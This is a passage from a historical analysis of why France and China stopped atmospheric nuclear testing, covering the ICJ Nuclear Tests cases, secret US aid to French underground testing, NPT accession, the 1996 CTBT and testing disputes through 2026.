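His argument weakens the claim about custom more than the claim about territory. Custom depends on what states believe the law to be, so ten years of Australian diplomatic notes were evidence against a customary ban. But a government does not normally give up sovereignty over its territory by protesting politely. Australia and New Zealand therefore had a reasonable case on fallout, from which the judges had been willing to protect them in June 1973, and a weaker one for a general ban.

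If the judges had reached these questions and ruled for France, they would have given both France and China a legal defence that neither had in 1963. The majority left the questions undecided, so Australia and New Zealand did not win, but they also avoided a ruling against them.

### New Zealand's attempt to reopen the case

In paragraph 63 of the New Zealand judgment, and in identical words in the Australian one, the judges wrote that the applicant could ask for an examination of the situation "if the basis of this Judgment were to be affected". They added that France's withdrawal from the General Act would not by itself prevent such a request.

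On 13 June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced eight more underground tests in the South Pacific. On 21 August New Zealand asked the court to reopen its earlier case against France, according to the International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with Paragraph 63* (1995). France no longer accepted the court's jurisdiction in general, so New Zealand could not easily bring a new case. Australia, Samoa, Solomon Islands, the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia asked to intervene.

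New Zealand argued that its 1973 application had covered all tests that caused contamination. It said the court had been able to close the case in 1974 only because everyone thought underground testing was safe. Scientists now warned that repeated explosions had weakened Mururoa and that the atoll might split and release radioactive waste into the ocean. The law had also changed, because France had accepted a duty to assess the effects of major projects before starting them in the Noumea Convention of 1986, which protects the South Pacific environment. New Zealand wanted the court to stop the tests unless such an assessment showed that they would not contaminate the sea.

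France, which sent lawyers this time, replied that the case had closed in 1974. It argued that its promise that year to end atmospheric tests was inseparable from its plan to move testing underground, and that underground tests could not undermine a judgment that rested partly on them. A new complaint would need new French consent, which France did not give.

France exploded the first device of the series on 5 September, before the hearings began. New Zealand's prime minister asked the court's president to use his emergency powers. The president declined, saying it would be difficult to act without prejudging the case.

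On 22 September the court dismissed the request by 12 votes to 3. The judges rejected part of the French argument, accepting that paragraph 63 could open a special procedure outside the ordinary routes for reviewing a judgment. But that procedure was available only if the basis of the 1974 judgment, France's promise to end atmospheric tests, had changed. France had kept that promise, so the judges did not consider the evidence about the atolls or the new environmental law. The three dissenters were Christopher Weeramantry, Abdul Koroma and Geoffrey Palmer, a former New Zealand prime minister whom New Zealand had appointed to the bench for the case.

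New Zealand's application was worded more broadly than Australia's, but this did not help it in 1995, when the court said it could not reconsider its earlier interpretation of the claim. In 1974 it had read the claim as covering only atmospheric tests, partly because New Zealand's prime minister had said the dispute would last until France gave an assurance about testing "of this kind". Australia had challenged only atmospheric tests, which may be why it tried to join New Zealand's case instead of reopening its own.

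The Independent reported that New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, said the court had decided "on purely technical grounds" and had not endorsed French testing. His description was fair, since the judges had added that their order did not affect states' duties to protect the environment.

### What the lawsuits gained

The lawsuits produced a legal duty that the 1963 treaty could not impose on a country that refused to join. The duty was stricter than the treaty in one respect, because the treaty has a withdrawal clause, while the judges held that France could not simply change its mind. It was narrower in other respects, because the Australian judgment described only an obligation not to test in the atmosphere in the South Pacific.

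France did not accept the court's authority in 1974, but in 1995 its lawyers cited its "commitment" of 1974 to defend its underground tests. The judges also confirmed in 1995 that New Zealand could have returned to the court if France had resumed atmospheric testing, which the court had already found France bound not to do.

The duty covered only what France had already announced it would do. The judges did not consider whether the lawsuits had influenced that announcement. They also could not force France to obey. Under the UN Charter a state can ask the Security Council to enforce a judgment, but France has a veto there.

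France withdrew its acceptance of the optional clause in 1974 and has not renewed it, so another government can sue France at the Court only under a treaty that provides for this or with France's agreement. The lawsuits won one promise from France, but they also led it to close the route that had made them possible. A state with nuclear weapons is unlikely to leave such a route open if it expects others to use it against its weapons programme.

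Australia and New Zealand had no obvious way to bring the same case against China. The Nationalist government, which later moved to Taipei, had accepted the optional clause for China in 1946, but Beijing announced in December 1972 that it did not recognise that declaration, and it made none of its own. China went on testing in the atmosphere for almost six years after the judgments.

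## Why France stopped atmospheric testing in 1974 and China in 1980

France and China stopped testing in the atmosphere six years apart, and both continued testing underground. The halts have four plausible explanations, each of which implies different timing.

| Explanation | What it predicts about timing |
|---|---|
| Outside pressure | The halt follows a rise in protest, and the country under more pressure stops first |
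| Legal exposure | The decision comes after the lawsuits of May 1973, and a state that no court can judge carries on |
| A finished series of high-yield tests | The halt comes soon after the last megaton explosion, whatever other governments do |
| An underground substitute | The halt waits until the shafts are ready, and underground tests soon follow |

### When France decided

France was interested in testing underground before Australia and New Zealand sued it in May 1973. That January, Spiers (1973) proposed in *US – French Military Cooperation* that American and French experts discuss French underground testing at their next talks on weapon safety. By March, the State Department knew that France was studying the idea. The lawsuits therefore cannot have started the planning, though they may have hastened it.

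Protest is harder to rule out as a cause. By January 1973 the Pacific campaign against French testing had been growing for more than a year, and Norman Kirk and Gough Whitlam had just taken office as prime ministers of New Zealand and Australia.

The French defence minister, Robert Galley, secretly visited the United States in the summer of 1973. In July he asked for help with underground testing, among other things, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation with Robert Galley* (1973). He met Kissinger again at the end of August, just after telling reporters in Tahiti that France would not agree to stop its atmospheric tests. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he described continuing the tests as "itself a form of deterrence", because people could see that France did not care what they thought.

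On 24 September, however, he told the American defense secretary, James Schlesinger, that France would hold one more atmospheric series, in 1974, and expected to test underground after that. France was withholding this news because it might increase public pressure to abandon the 1974 series. The French also still had technical problems, such as how to calibrate the yield of an underground explosion, that might delay the change. A Pentagon official's record of the meeting is attached to Scowcroft's *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*.

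France's plan to stop therefore existed more than eight months before its public statement of June 1974. The plan also predates President Giscard d'Estaing, who took office in May 1974 and got the credit for the halt. Galley's secrecy shows that protest worried the French government, which responded by hiding its schedule rather than bringing the halt forward.

### What France still needed from the open air

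France exploded its last megaton device in 1971. By 1973 its designers were working on lighter warheads, so that missiles could fly further or carry several at once. Galley told Kissinger that France had just successfully tested two different triggers, the fission devices that set off a hydrogen bomb. Small devices like these are easier to test in a shaft than megaton bombs.

France could move its tests underground once it had finished its megaton tests, but this does not explain why it kept testing in the atmosphere for three more years. In September 1974 it exploded a 332-kiloton device, and none of its underground tests over the next four years exceeded 64 kilotons. France may have used its last atmospheric test series for a yield that it could not yet contain beneath an atoll.

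Cost was a reason to keep testing in the atmosphere. The State Department estimated that moving underground would add 15 to 20 million dollars to the programme. Better measurements may have justified the expense, and protest was another reason to move underground.

France conducted its first underground test in Polynesia on 5 June 1975, less than nine months after its last atmospheric test. The device was exploded in a shaft more than 600 metres deep at Fangataufa and yielded about five kilotons. This timing fits the fourth explanation best, because France stopped testing in the atmosphere only when it could test underground.

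### American help with underground testing

Kennedy had hinted in 1963 at help that would make French atmospheric tests unnecessary. Large-scale help began under Nixon, for other reasons. According to the Wilson Center, Nixon decided to assist the French nuclear force after meeting President Pompidou in February 1970. The first measures, in March 1971, were modest. American experts helped make France's existing missiles more reliable and prepared to discuss weapon safety. In March 1973 Nixon added advice on protecting missiles from nuclear effects, and intelligence on Soviet missile defences.

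Washington did not ask France to sign the test ban in return for the aid, or to commit its force to NATO, the condition that had made Kennedy's offer unacceptable to de Gaulle. Kissinger said the "real quid pro quo" was the general direction of French policy. He also hoped to use the aid to encourage rivalry between France and Britain and keep Western Europe from uniting against the United States.

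In 1973 Galley went further and asked for "negative guidance" on warheads, meaning that American experts would tell the French when their designs were on the wrong track without supplying any designs themselves. Kissinger thought this would not need congressional approval. Former officials told the political scientist Richard Ullman, who revealed the cooperation in 1989, that France did get such guidance. The documents do not show when France received it, and in the autumn of 1975 Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt was still telling the French that the White House had not approved it.

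Kissinger could have made this help conditional on an end to atmospheric testing, but he did not. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973) records that before the August meeting John Foster, by then a Pentagon consultant, asked whether he could indicate to the French that "we don't mind their atmospheric testing". Kissinger replied that the United States had not objected to other countries' tests. He then told Galley that France was right to seem unyielding and offered him the use of American underground test facilities.

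Schlesinger warned Galley in September that accusations of helping French atmospheric tests would embarrass Washington. The cooperation was mostly about missiles, but he said that if it ever became public, it would be better for people to know that it was helping France move its tests underground.

Little of the new American help arrived before France stopped atmospheric testing. France was buying drilling rigs from American companies, but relations between the two governments soured over the Middle East war of October 1973. At the end of 1974 a Pentagon official described Galley's new requests as "essentially dormant". Giscard raised the subject with President Ford that December, after the last atmospheric test, and in January 1975 the French sent a long list of topics, which included testing their own devices in Nevada. Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National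 Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, advised Ford not to pursue this because Congress would have to approve it. In February the French atomic energy commission was trying to buy cables for its underground tests through a New York broker, and Sonnenfeldt advised Kissinger to hold off even on that.

Ford approved American help with French underground testing on 23 June 1975, eighteen days after France's first underground test at Fangataufa. Kissinger wrote in *National Security Decision Memorandum 299* that the help was meant to make French underground tests safer and to encourage the French "to refrain from further atmospheric testing" by moving all their nuclear tests underground. American experts could share technical information on instruments and on containing explosions, including some classified as secret, but no weapon-design data. The United States would not test French devices. Kissinger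 also told officials to consider any limits that the 1963 treaty placed on the help.

Since the approval came after France had stopped, it could at most have kept France from going back. Schlesinger wanted to expose French missile materials, but not warheads, to American underground explosions, because the wet ground beneath the French site probably made such experiments impossible there. He warned in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Schlesinger to President Ford* that a refusal could lead to "a possible extension of their atmospheric test program". He thought this was a real risk, or at least found it a useful argument. Ford's directive on missile aid, which he also signed on 23 June, did not let the French expose such materials in Nevada.

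France never resumed atmospheric testing. By 1975 it had other reasons not to, since its president had said publicly that the tests were over and the International Court of Justice had ruled that France was bound by his statement. The lawsuits may therefore have done more to make the halt permanent than to cause it.

### Why China took until 1980

China first tested underground in 1969, eleven years before its last atmospheric test. *Our Country Has Conducted Another Underground Nuclear Test* (1977), a translation of a Chinese press notice by the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, describes the test of 17 October 1976 as "another successful underground nuclear test". China had carried out four underground tests by the end of 1978.

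This is hard to reconcile with what a Chinese official said two years later. On 16 October 1980, China exploded a device of about 200 kilotons in the atmosphere. When the American embassy protested about the fallout, Ji Chaozhu of the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that radiation levels were low and that China needed atmospheric tests until it had an underground test capability. According to the National Security Archive, he also said that China could stop sooner if the United States provided the help China had asked for.

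Ji may have meant the ability to contain larger explosions underground. China's underground test of 1978, its first in a vertical shaft, yielded only about 3.4 kilotons, and the device of October 1980 was nearly sixty times as powerful. Four underground tests in ten years were also too few to support a weapons programme. China later learned to contain much bigger explosions. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported an underground test of about one megaton at Lop Nur in 1992.

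Large yields were one reason to test in the open air, and testing delivery by aircraft was another. American intelligence analysts thought that China's thirteenth test, of only 8 kilotons, might have been a trial of a tactical weapon dropped by a fighter aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A shaft could have contained an explosion of that size, but an airdrop had to be tested in the open air. The test of October 1980 may also have been an airdrop trial, repeating one from September 1979 in which the bomb's parachute failed and it hit the ground without exploding. If so, the needs of the programme determined the date of China's last atmospheric test.

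Ji was also bargaining. The Chinese had discussed American help with underground testing when Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping met President Carter in Washington. One National Security Archive account dates the meeting to 1980, but the State Department's *January–September 1979* puts the visit between 28 January and 1 February 1979. It is unclear who raised the subject. The Archive's 2013 account describes a Chinese request, whereas Burr (2010) refers to an offer by Carter that caused consternation in the State Department.

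In December 1979, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown prepared to visit China, the US government was still considering selling China equipment for underground tests. Vance opposed the sale in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*. He wrote that the Soviet Union, India and others would see it as the start of a nuclear relationship, and that it would undercut the negotiations for a complete test ban. He expected growing diplomatic pressure to move China's tests underground in time without American help, and said that this was "what happened in the case of the French".

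That comparison left out American aid to France, and pressure was not the only thing that had influenced the French. But Vance was right about the outcome, since China carried out its last atmospheric test ten months later. Ji was still asking for help then, which suggests China had not received what it wanted. The published documents do not make clear what Carter finally decided.

There is little sign that pressure on China had increased much in those ten months. China had dismissed an American complaint about fallout in 1976, and the protest of October 1980 came after the last test. That protest may have discouraged another test, because China had established diplomatic relations with the United States in 1979 and now had more to lose from a quarrel. But Ji's remark that China could stop "more quickly" with help implies that it already intended to stop.

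China resumed underground testing in 1982 and continued it in the following years. In October 1984 American instruments recorded signals from Lop Nur that officials presumed came from an underground explosion, according to the Press' *Chinese N-Test* (1984). Histories of the programme usually date China's public pledge to give up atmospheric tests to 1986 and attribute it to the premier, Zhao Ziyang. By then China had not tested in the atmosphere for more than five years, so the pledge required no change in its testing. Under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in 1974, such a promise might bind China legally, but no court has ruled on it.

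### Comparing the two halts

China stopped even though no court had jurisdiction over it, so legal exposure does not explain both halts. Completing a high-yield series does not explain them either, since China later conducted an underground test of about a megaton.

Both countries had an underground programme to move to, which they needed if they were to keep testing. But having one was not enough to make them stop atmospheric tests. France tested underground in Algeria from 1961 to 1966 and then returned to the atmosphere, and China used both methods for eleven years.

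The difference in how France and China moved to underground testing is the best evidence that pressure mattered. France stopped atmospheric testing before its first underground explosion in Polynesia, even though underground testing cost more. China faced no comparable campaign and kept testing in the atmosphere long after its first underground test. The comparison is imperfect because France had more experience of underground testing, and China may have been slower to develop shafts for larger devices.

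France may also have stopped six years before China because it started testing earlier. France stopped about fourteen and a half years after its first test, and China exactly sixteen years after its own. The Soviet Union and the United States had tested in the atmosphere for thirteen and seventeen years respectively when they stopped in 1962. A country developing hydrogen bombs may need atmospheric tests for roughly that long, regardless of its neighbours' objections. But Britain stopped after about six years, having gained access to American weapons data, and the superpowers might have continued without the treaty.

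Two holdouts are too few to show how much the protests shortened either programme. The documents that would help most are in France and China. When the Wilson Center published its American documents on the secret aid, the French ones were apparently unavailable because French law restricts access to records that could spread knowledge of nuclear weapons. Most of what is known about French and Chinese intentions therefore comes from American notes of conversations with Galley and Ji, who were both asking for help and had reason to present their plans in a way that would get it.

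## How France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed the comprehensive test ban

France and China stopped testing in the atmosphere but have never joined the 1963 treaty. Both did join the NPT in 1992, and in 1996 both signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which also forbids underground tests. By the time they signed, neither treaty hindered their weapons programmes much.

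| | France | China |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test | February 1960 | October 1964 |
| Public promise not to help others get the bomb | 1968 | 1984 |
| Joined the NPT | August 1992 | March 1992 |
| Last nuclear test | 27 January 1996 | 29 July 1996 |
| Signed the CTBT | 24 September 1996 | 24 September 1996 |
| Ratified the CTBT | April 1998 | No |

### The cutoff date

Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. France and China both met that condition, so the treaty recognised them alongside the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. India first tested in 1974, so it did not qualify.

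Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help other countries make them. They also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty does not limit their arsenals or stop them from testing. All other parties give up the right to nuclear weapons and open their nuclear facilities to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

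The 1963 treaty would have held back the French and Chinese nuclear programmes, whereas the NPT accepted both and held back countries that worried Paris and Beijing, such as West Germany and Japan. By joining the NPT, the two governments would have given up little except some freedom over nuclear exports, yet they stayed out for 24 years.

### France's pledge of 1968

France had a seat on the committee in Geneva that negotiated the NPT but left it empty, because de Gaulle thought only nuclear powers should negotiate about nuclear weapons. The historian Jonathan Hunt uses government archives to describe French policy in the Wilson Center's *A project that, in its letter if not its spirit*. French officials complained that the treaty would "consolidate nuclear monopolies" and "legalize discrimination between States", although that discrimination favoured France.

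The French also had a strong reason to want the treaty to succeed, since it could keep West Germany from getting the bomb. In early 1967 Francis Perrin, the high commissioner of the French atomic energy commission, thought that a West German arsenal would end France's dominant position in the European Communities. He dismissed the hostility to the treaty inside the government as an after-the-fact justification of France's decision to build a bomb. He still advised against signing, and suggested that France instead publicly promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help other countries make them.

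In the spring of 1968 France could have wrecked the negotiations. The three sponsors had paired the treaty with a Security Council resolution offering guarantees to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. The Taipei government still held China's seat and would have welcomed anything Beijing opposed, so France was the only permanent member likely to use its veto. Foreign Ministry lawyers objected that the resolution gave the situation "an anti-Chinese character" and might license preventive wars, but they did not recommend a veto. Another official warned against defeating a project that most countries without nuclear weapons wanted.

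On 12 June 1968 the French delegate, Armand Bérard, abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He said France would not sign, because the real issue was disarmament, but would behave exactly like the states that joined. France therefore accepted the treaty's main rule without appearing to endorse an arrangement that Washington and Moscow had worked out between them.

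### French exports

Perrin said that French policy since 1958 had been to refuse to help other countries build the bomb. That claim is hard to reconcile with France's help to Israel, which included a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium. De Gaulle tried to end that help in 1960, but French companies kept working in Israel for several years.

The 1968 pledge also left France free to export sensitive nuclear equipment. The NPT allows its parties to sell such equipment, even to countries outside the treaty, if the buyer accepts IAEA inspection of it. In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell plutonium extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan on those terms. The United States objected strongly, and India's explosion in 1974 had just shown that a country could make a nuclear explosive with plutonium from a civilian programme.

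France began meeting the other main nuclear exporters in London in 1975 to agree common rules. South Korea gave up its purchase of a French reprocessing plant in early 1976, and that December France announced that it would sell no more of them. In 1978 it stopped work on the one it had sold to Pakistan. In 1991 it began to require buyers to put all their nuclear facilities under inspection, not just the equipment it sold them. France's 1968 pledge to act as if it had joined the treaty had not stopped the sales to South Korea and Pakistan. Pressure from Washington and the Indian test did more to change French policy.

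### China's slower turn

Chinese officials were much more hostile to the NPT. They attacked the idea as a new form of colonialism, according to Hunt, and kept calling the treaty a superpower plot through the 1970s. China made no promise like the one France made in 1968.

China began to change its position in the 1980s, when it wanted foreign reactors and technology for its economic reforms. It joined the IAEA in 1984, and the same year Premier Zhao Ziyang said that China neither encouraged the spread of nuclear weapons nor helped other countries to develop them. But the US State Department had concluded in 1983 that China was helping Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. In 1991 it became public that China was also building a reactor in Algeria, which was outside the NPT and had not put the reactor under inspection. Algeria agreed to inspections early in 1992.

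France had tightened its nuclear export controls long before it joined the NPT, but China did much of this work after joining. In the mid-1990s a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for centrifuges used to enrich uranium. After American protests, Beijing promised in May 1996 not to help nuclear facilities that were not under inspection. It issued export regulations in 1997 and in 2004 joined the exporters' group that had grown out of the London meetings.

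### Why both joined in 1992

President François Mitterrand announced in June 1991 that France would join the NPT. Two months later the Chinese premier, Li Peng, told the visiting Japanese prime minister that China had decided in principle to do the same.

The end of the Cold War explains why France and China joined when they did better than the treaty's offer of recognised nuclear status, which had been open to both since 1968. France had objected to a world run jointly by Washington and Moscow, and by 1991 the Soviet Union was close to collapse. The two German states had also removed an old French worry by confirming in 1990 that a united Germany would not have nuclear weapons.

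The Gulf War gave both governments another reason to join the NPT. Inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member that had once bought a reactor from France, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. The treaty now needed support, and staying outside it looked worse. Joining might also help China repair its relations with the West, which had suffered after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989.

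In 1963, France and China each made the other's position easier to defend. When France announced in 1991 that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China's position probably became harder to defend, since China would have been the only one of the five nuclear powers outside the treaty. China announced its own decision so soon afterward that the French move probably influenced it, though Beijing did not say so.

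The accessions did not restrict nuclear testing. France continued testing until 15 July 1991, six weeks after Mitterrand's announcement. China conducted an underground test of about a megaton in May 1992, some ten weeks after it joined.

### Chirac's last series

Mitterrand's government suspended French tests in April 1992, at first until the end of the year. The Soviet Union had already held its last test, on 24 October 1990 in the Arctic, when it exploded eight devices totalling 70 kilotons, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. The United States held its last test in September 1992, and Britain, which tested in Nevada, had to stop as well. Mitterrand extended the French moratorium in 1993.

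Jacques Chirac, who succeeded Mitterrand in May 1995, announced eight tests that June and promised to sign a complete ban once France had carried them out. He said France needed the tests to be sure its weapons were safe and reliable, and to gather data for simulating explosions by computer. French weapons designers also wanted to check a new warhead for submarine missiles.

The reaction was stronger than in the early 1970s. Australia and New Zealand recalled their ambassadors, consumers in several countries boycotted French wine, and French commandos seized Greenpeace ships near Mururoa. After the first explosion, in September, rioters in Tahiti set fire to the airport terminal. In opinion polls, most people in France also opposed the tests. New Zealand tried unsuccessfully to reopen its old court case. In December the UN General Assembly voted 85 to 18, with 43 abstentions, to deplore all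 current testing.

Chirac stopped after six tests, the last at Fangataufa on 27 January 1996, and announced two days later that French testing was over for good. He may have dropped two planned tests because of the protests, but he also said that France had the data it needed. In March France signed the protocols to the South Pacific nuclear-free zone treaty. It then dismantled its Pacific test site, while the United States, Russia and China have kept theirs.

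### China tests until the last moment

China did not join the moratorium. It carried out eight tests after the last American one, including one on 15 May 1995, four days after the NPT's members had agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely and asked the nuclear powers for the "utmost restraint" in testing. It tested again in August, and Japan froze its grant aid to China in response. China still drew much smaller protests than France, which was testing in the same months.

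Western analysts think China was using these tests to develop smaller warheads for a new generation of mobile missiles. It carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, the day negotiators in Geneva resumed work on the CTBT, and declared a moratorium starting the next day.

China explained its moratorium in a statement to the United Nations (Qin, 1996, *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China*). China described the moratorium as a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons, but also said that it had now built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force".

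The statement ended with requests much like those of 1963, including the withdrawal of nuclear weapons kept abroad and a complete ban on them. In the 1960s Beijing had refused to give up testing while such demands went unmet. By 1996 they were no closer to being met, but it stopped testing anyway, and the main change since the 1960s was in the state of its own arsenal.

### The negotiations in Geneva

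The United Nations' disarmament conference in Geneva began formal talks on a complete ban in January 1994. France and China took part from the start, though neither had taken part in the 1963 talks in Moscow.

Neither France nor China wanted a complete ban at first. France and Britain asked for the right to carry out occasional tests to check that their weapons were safe, but dropped the request in April 1995, just before the conference on extending the NPT. The nuclear powers also argued over whether the treaty should allow very small explosions. On 10 August 1995, at the height of the anger over Chirac's plans to resume testing, France announced its support for banning all nuclear explosions, however small. The United States did the same the next day.

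China asked for an exception for peaceful explosions, such as digging canals, which the Americans and others rejected because nobody could tell them from weapon tests. China gave way in June 1996. In return, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the treaty lets a conference held every ten years consider allowing underground explosions for peaceful purposes. The conference can recommend a change only if no party objects, so the concession was mostly symbolic.

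China and the United States also disagreed about inspections. China did not want inspections based on American intelligence, and it wanted them to be harder to authorize than the United States did. In the last weeks of the negotiations, the two governments worked out a compromise that required 30 of the 51 votes on the treaty's executive council to approve an inspection.

India then blocked the text at the Geneva conference, which could only act by consensus. Australia took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. All five recognised nuclear powers signed on 24 September, with China right after the United States.

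### Why they signed

Chirac and the Chinese leadership gave different reasons for signing, and historians can add several more. None fully explains the decisions, but some fit the dates better than others.

Principle is the weakest explanation for why France and China joined these treaties. Both governments had objected in 1963 that the Moscow treaty left underground testing legal, and the CTBT met that objection. But the *People's Daily* had rejected even a complete ban in November 1964, and France resumed testing in 1995 while one was under negotiation.

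The end of the Cold War made a complete ban possible because the superpowers had stopped testing. But it does not explain when France and China stopped, since both kept testing for more than three years after the last American test.

Pressure around the NPT mainly gave France and China a deadline for ending their tests. In May 1995, as part of the bargain for extending the NPT, its members called for a test ban treaty by the end of 1996. *Uphold International Consensus on Nuclear-Test-Ban, Safeguard International Peace and Security* (2017), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the extension as an "important prerequisite" for the CTBT. Both countries tested after the extension, but they planned their last series to finish in time. Chirac scheduled his eight tests to end by May 1996, and China stopped eight weeks before it signed. The pressure therefore shortened both programmes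 without stopping either government from finishing the tests it most wanted.

The explanation that best fits the timing is that France and China signed the test ban because they had finished their testing programmes. French officials said their last tests would give them the data they needed, and on the day of its last explosion China announced that its arsenal was effective. India had called for a test ban since 1954 but refused to sign this one. At the time it had carried out a single test, and the NPT did not recognise it as a nuclear power. Its refusal suggests that a completed programme and recognised status mattered more than a country's general views on testing.

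Computer simulation made the decision easier for France. Engineers can study a warhead's components in the laboratory with powerful X-rays and lasers, then calculate how the whole weapon would behave. But they have to check the calculations against real explosions, so simulation was also a reason for Chirac's last tests. Less is known about Chinese simulation. China had far fewer tests to draw on than France or the United States, so it had the most to lose from stopping. The Chinese ministry said in 2017 that China had tested least of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, though Britain is usually credited with the same total and also had American data.

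Signing the test ban in 1996 with the other four nuclear powers also helped China's status, because it let China appear as a responsible member of the group it had once accused of running a monopoly. France benefited in a similar way, and it badly needed good publicity after the anger over its 1995 nuclear tests.

### Why China has not ratified

France and Britain ratified the CTBT on the same day in April 1998. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. China has not ratified it either, although in 2017 its foreign ministry was still promising to "do its utmost" to do so.

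China loses little by delaying ratification of the comprehensive test ban. The treaty cannot enter into force until the United States, India and several others also ratify it, so Chinese ratification alone would not bring it into effect. As a signatory, China is already expected not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, so it accepts a duty not to test. It can keep that promise and get credit for it while remaining freer to change its mind than France, which has ratified.

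### Testing restraint by 2026

The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported in early September that 179 states had ratified the treaty. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, counted fewer than twelve nuclear tests in the past three decades, after more than 2,000 in the decades from 1945. India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out the known tests in the later period. None of the five recognised nuclear powers is known to have carried out a full-scale test since China's last one.

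Russia weakened this restraint in November 2023, when it withdrew its ratification of the comprehensive test ban. Russian officials said the country would still not test unless the United States did. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to international organisations in Vienna, later repeated the warning and said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, according to Panamericana.

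On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War, the new name for the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was hard to interpret. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so all the time without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests. Experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, other countries would too and would catch up on nuclear knowledge. China would gain more from each new test than the United States, because it has carried out far fewer.

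The United States explained the order on 6 February 2026, a day after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Geneva conference that Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests. In his speech (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*), he accused China of a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", exploding a device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

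The published evidence neither confirms nor disproves the accusation. In a statement from the CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's monitoring network, Floyd said its instruments had detected two very small tremors, twelve seconds apart, at the time the Americans gave. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these were far smaller, so nobody could say with confidence what caused them.

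*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that Norwegian seismologists also recorded a small signal from the region. The signal had features of an explosion, but a natural earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (Polish Institute of International Affairs, 2026) noted on 17 February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the American claim.

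Decoupling makes the case harder to settle. According to a 2012 American study that Liang cites, it could reduce the apparent size of an explosion in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tons, well below what the global network can identify. The study also found that designers would struggle to predict how well the cavity would hide the explosion. China has some motive to test in secret, since explosions of 100 tons to a kiloton could help it improve its designs, but that isn't evidence that it has done so.

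China denied the claim and accused Washington of inventing a pretext for its own tests. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, argued that the claim was "completely groundless" because the monitoring network had found nothing like a nuclear test, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Li Song Firmly Refutes U.S. Accusation* (2026). This went too far, because the network could have missed an explosion that small. Inspectors could not settle the dispute either. The CTBT allows them to visit a suspicious site only once it is in force, and it was not, partly because neither the United States nor China had ratified it.

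The United States and China have looked for a substitute. In September 2026 Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that American officials had pressed China in confidential talks about its Lop Nur test site and proposed installing radiation and seismic sensors. In October *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was also pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the American nuclear weapons agency, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to learn how to detect smaller nuclear tests.

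The NPT, which France and China joined in 1992, is also under strain. In May 2026 its members ended a four-week review conference in New York without an agreed document, for the third time running. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) puts much of the blame on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. Testing did not cause the failure. According to an analyst quoted in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), a late draft still mentioned the risk that Russia, China and the United States would resume tests.

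On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported that Xi called on governments to adhere to the NPT, though Beijing had attacked it throughout the treaty's first two decades. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their statement, published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention nuclear testing.

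## When a two-power agreement can do without the other capable states

In 1963 three governments banned atmospheric tests without waiting for France and China. In 1996 the negotiators of the CTBT instead required 44 named states to ratify the treaty before it could take effect, and it still has not taken effect. The better approach depends largely on how much damage a state can do from outside the agreement.

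### Starting small or waiting for everyone

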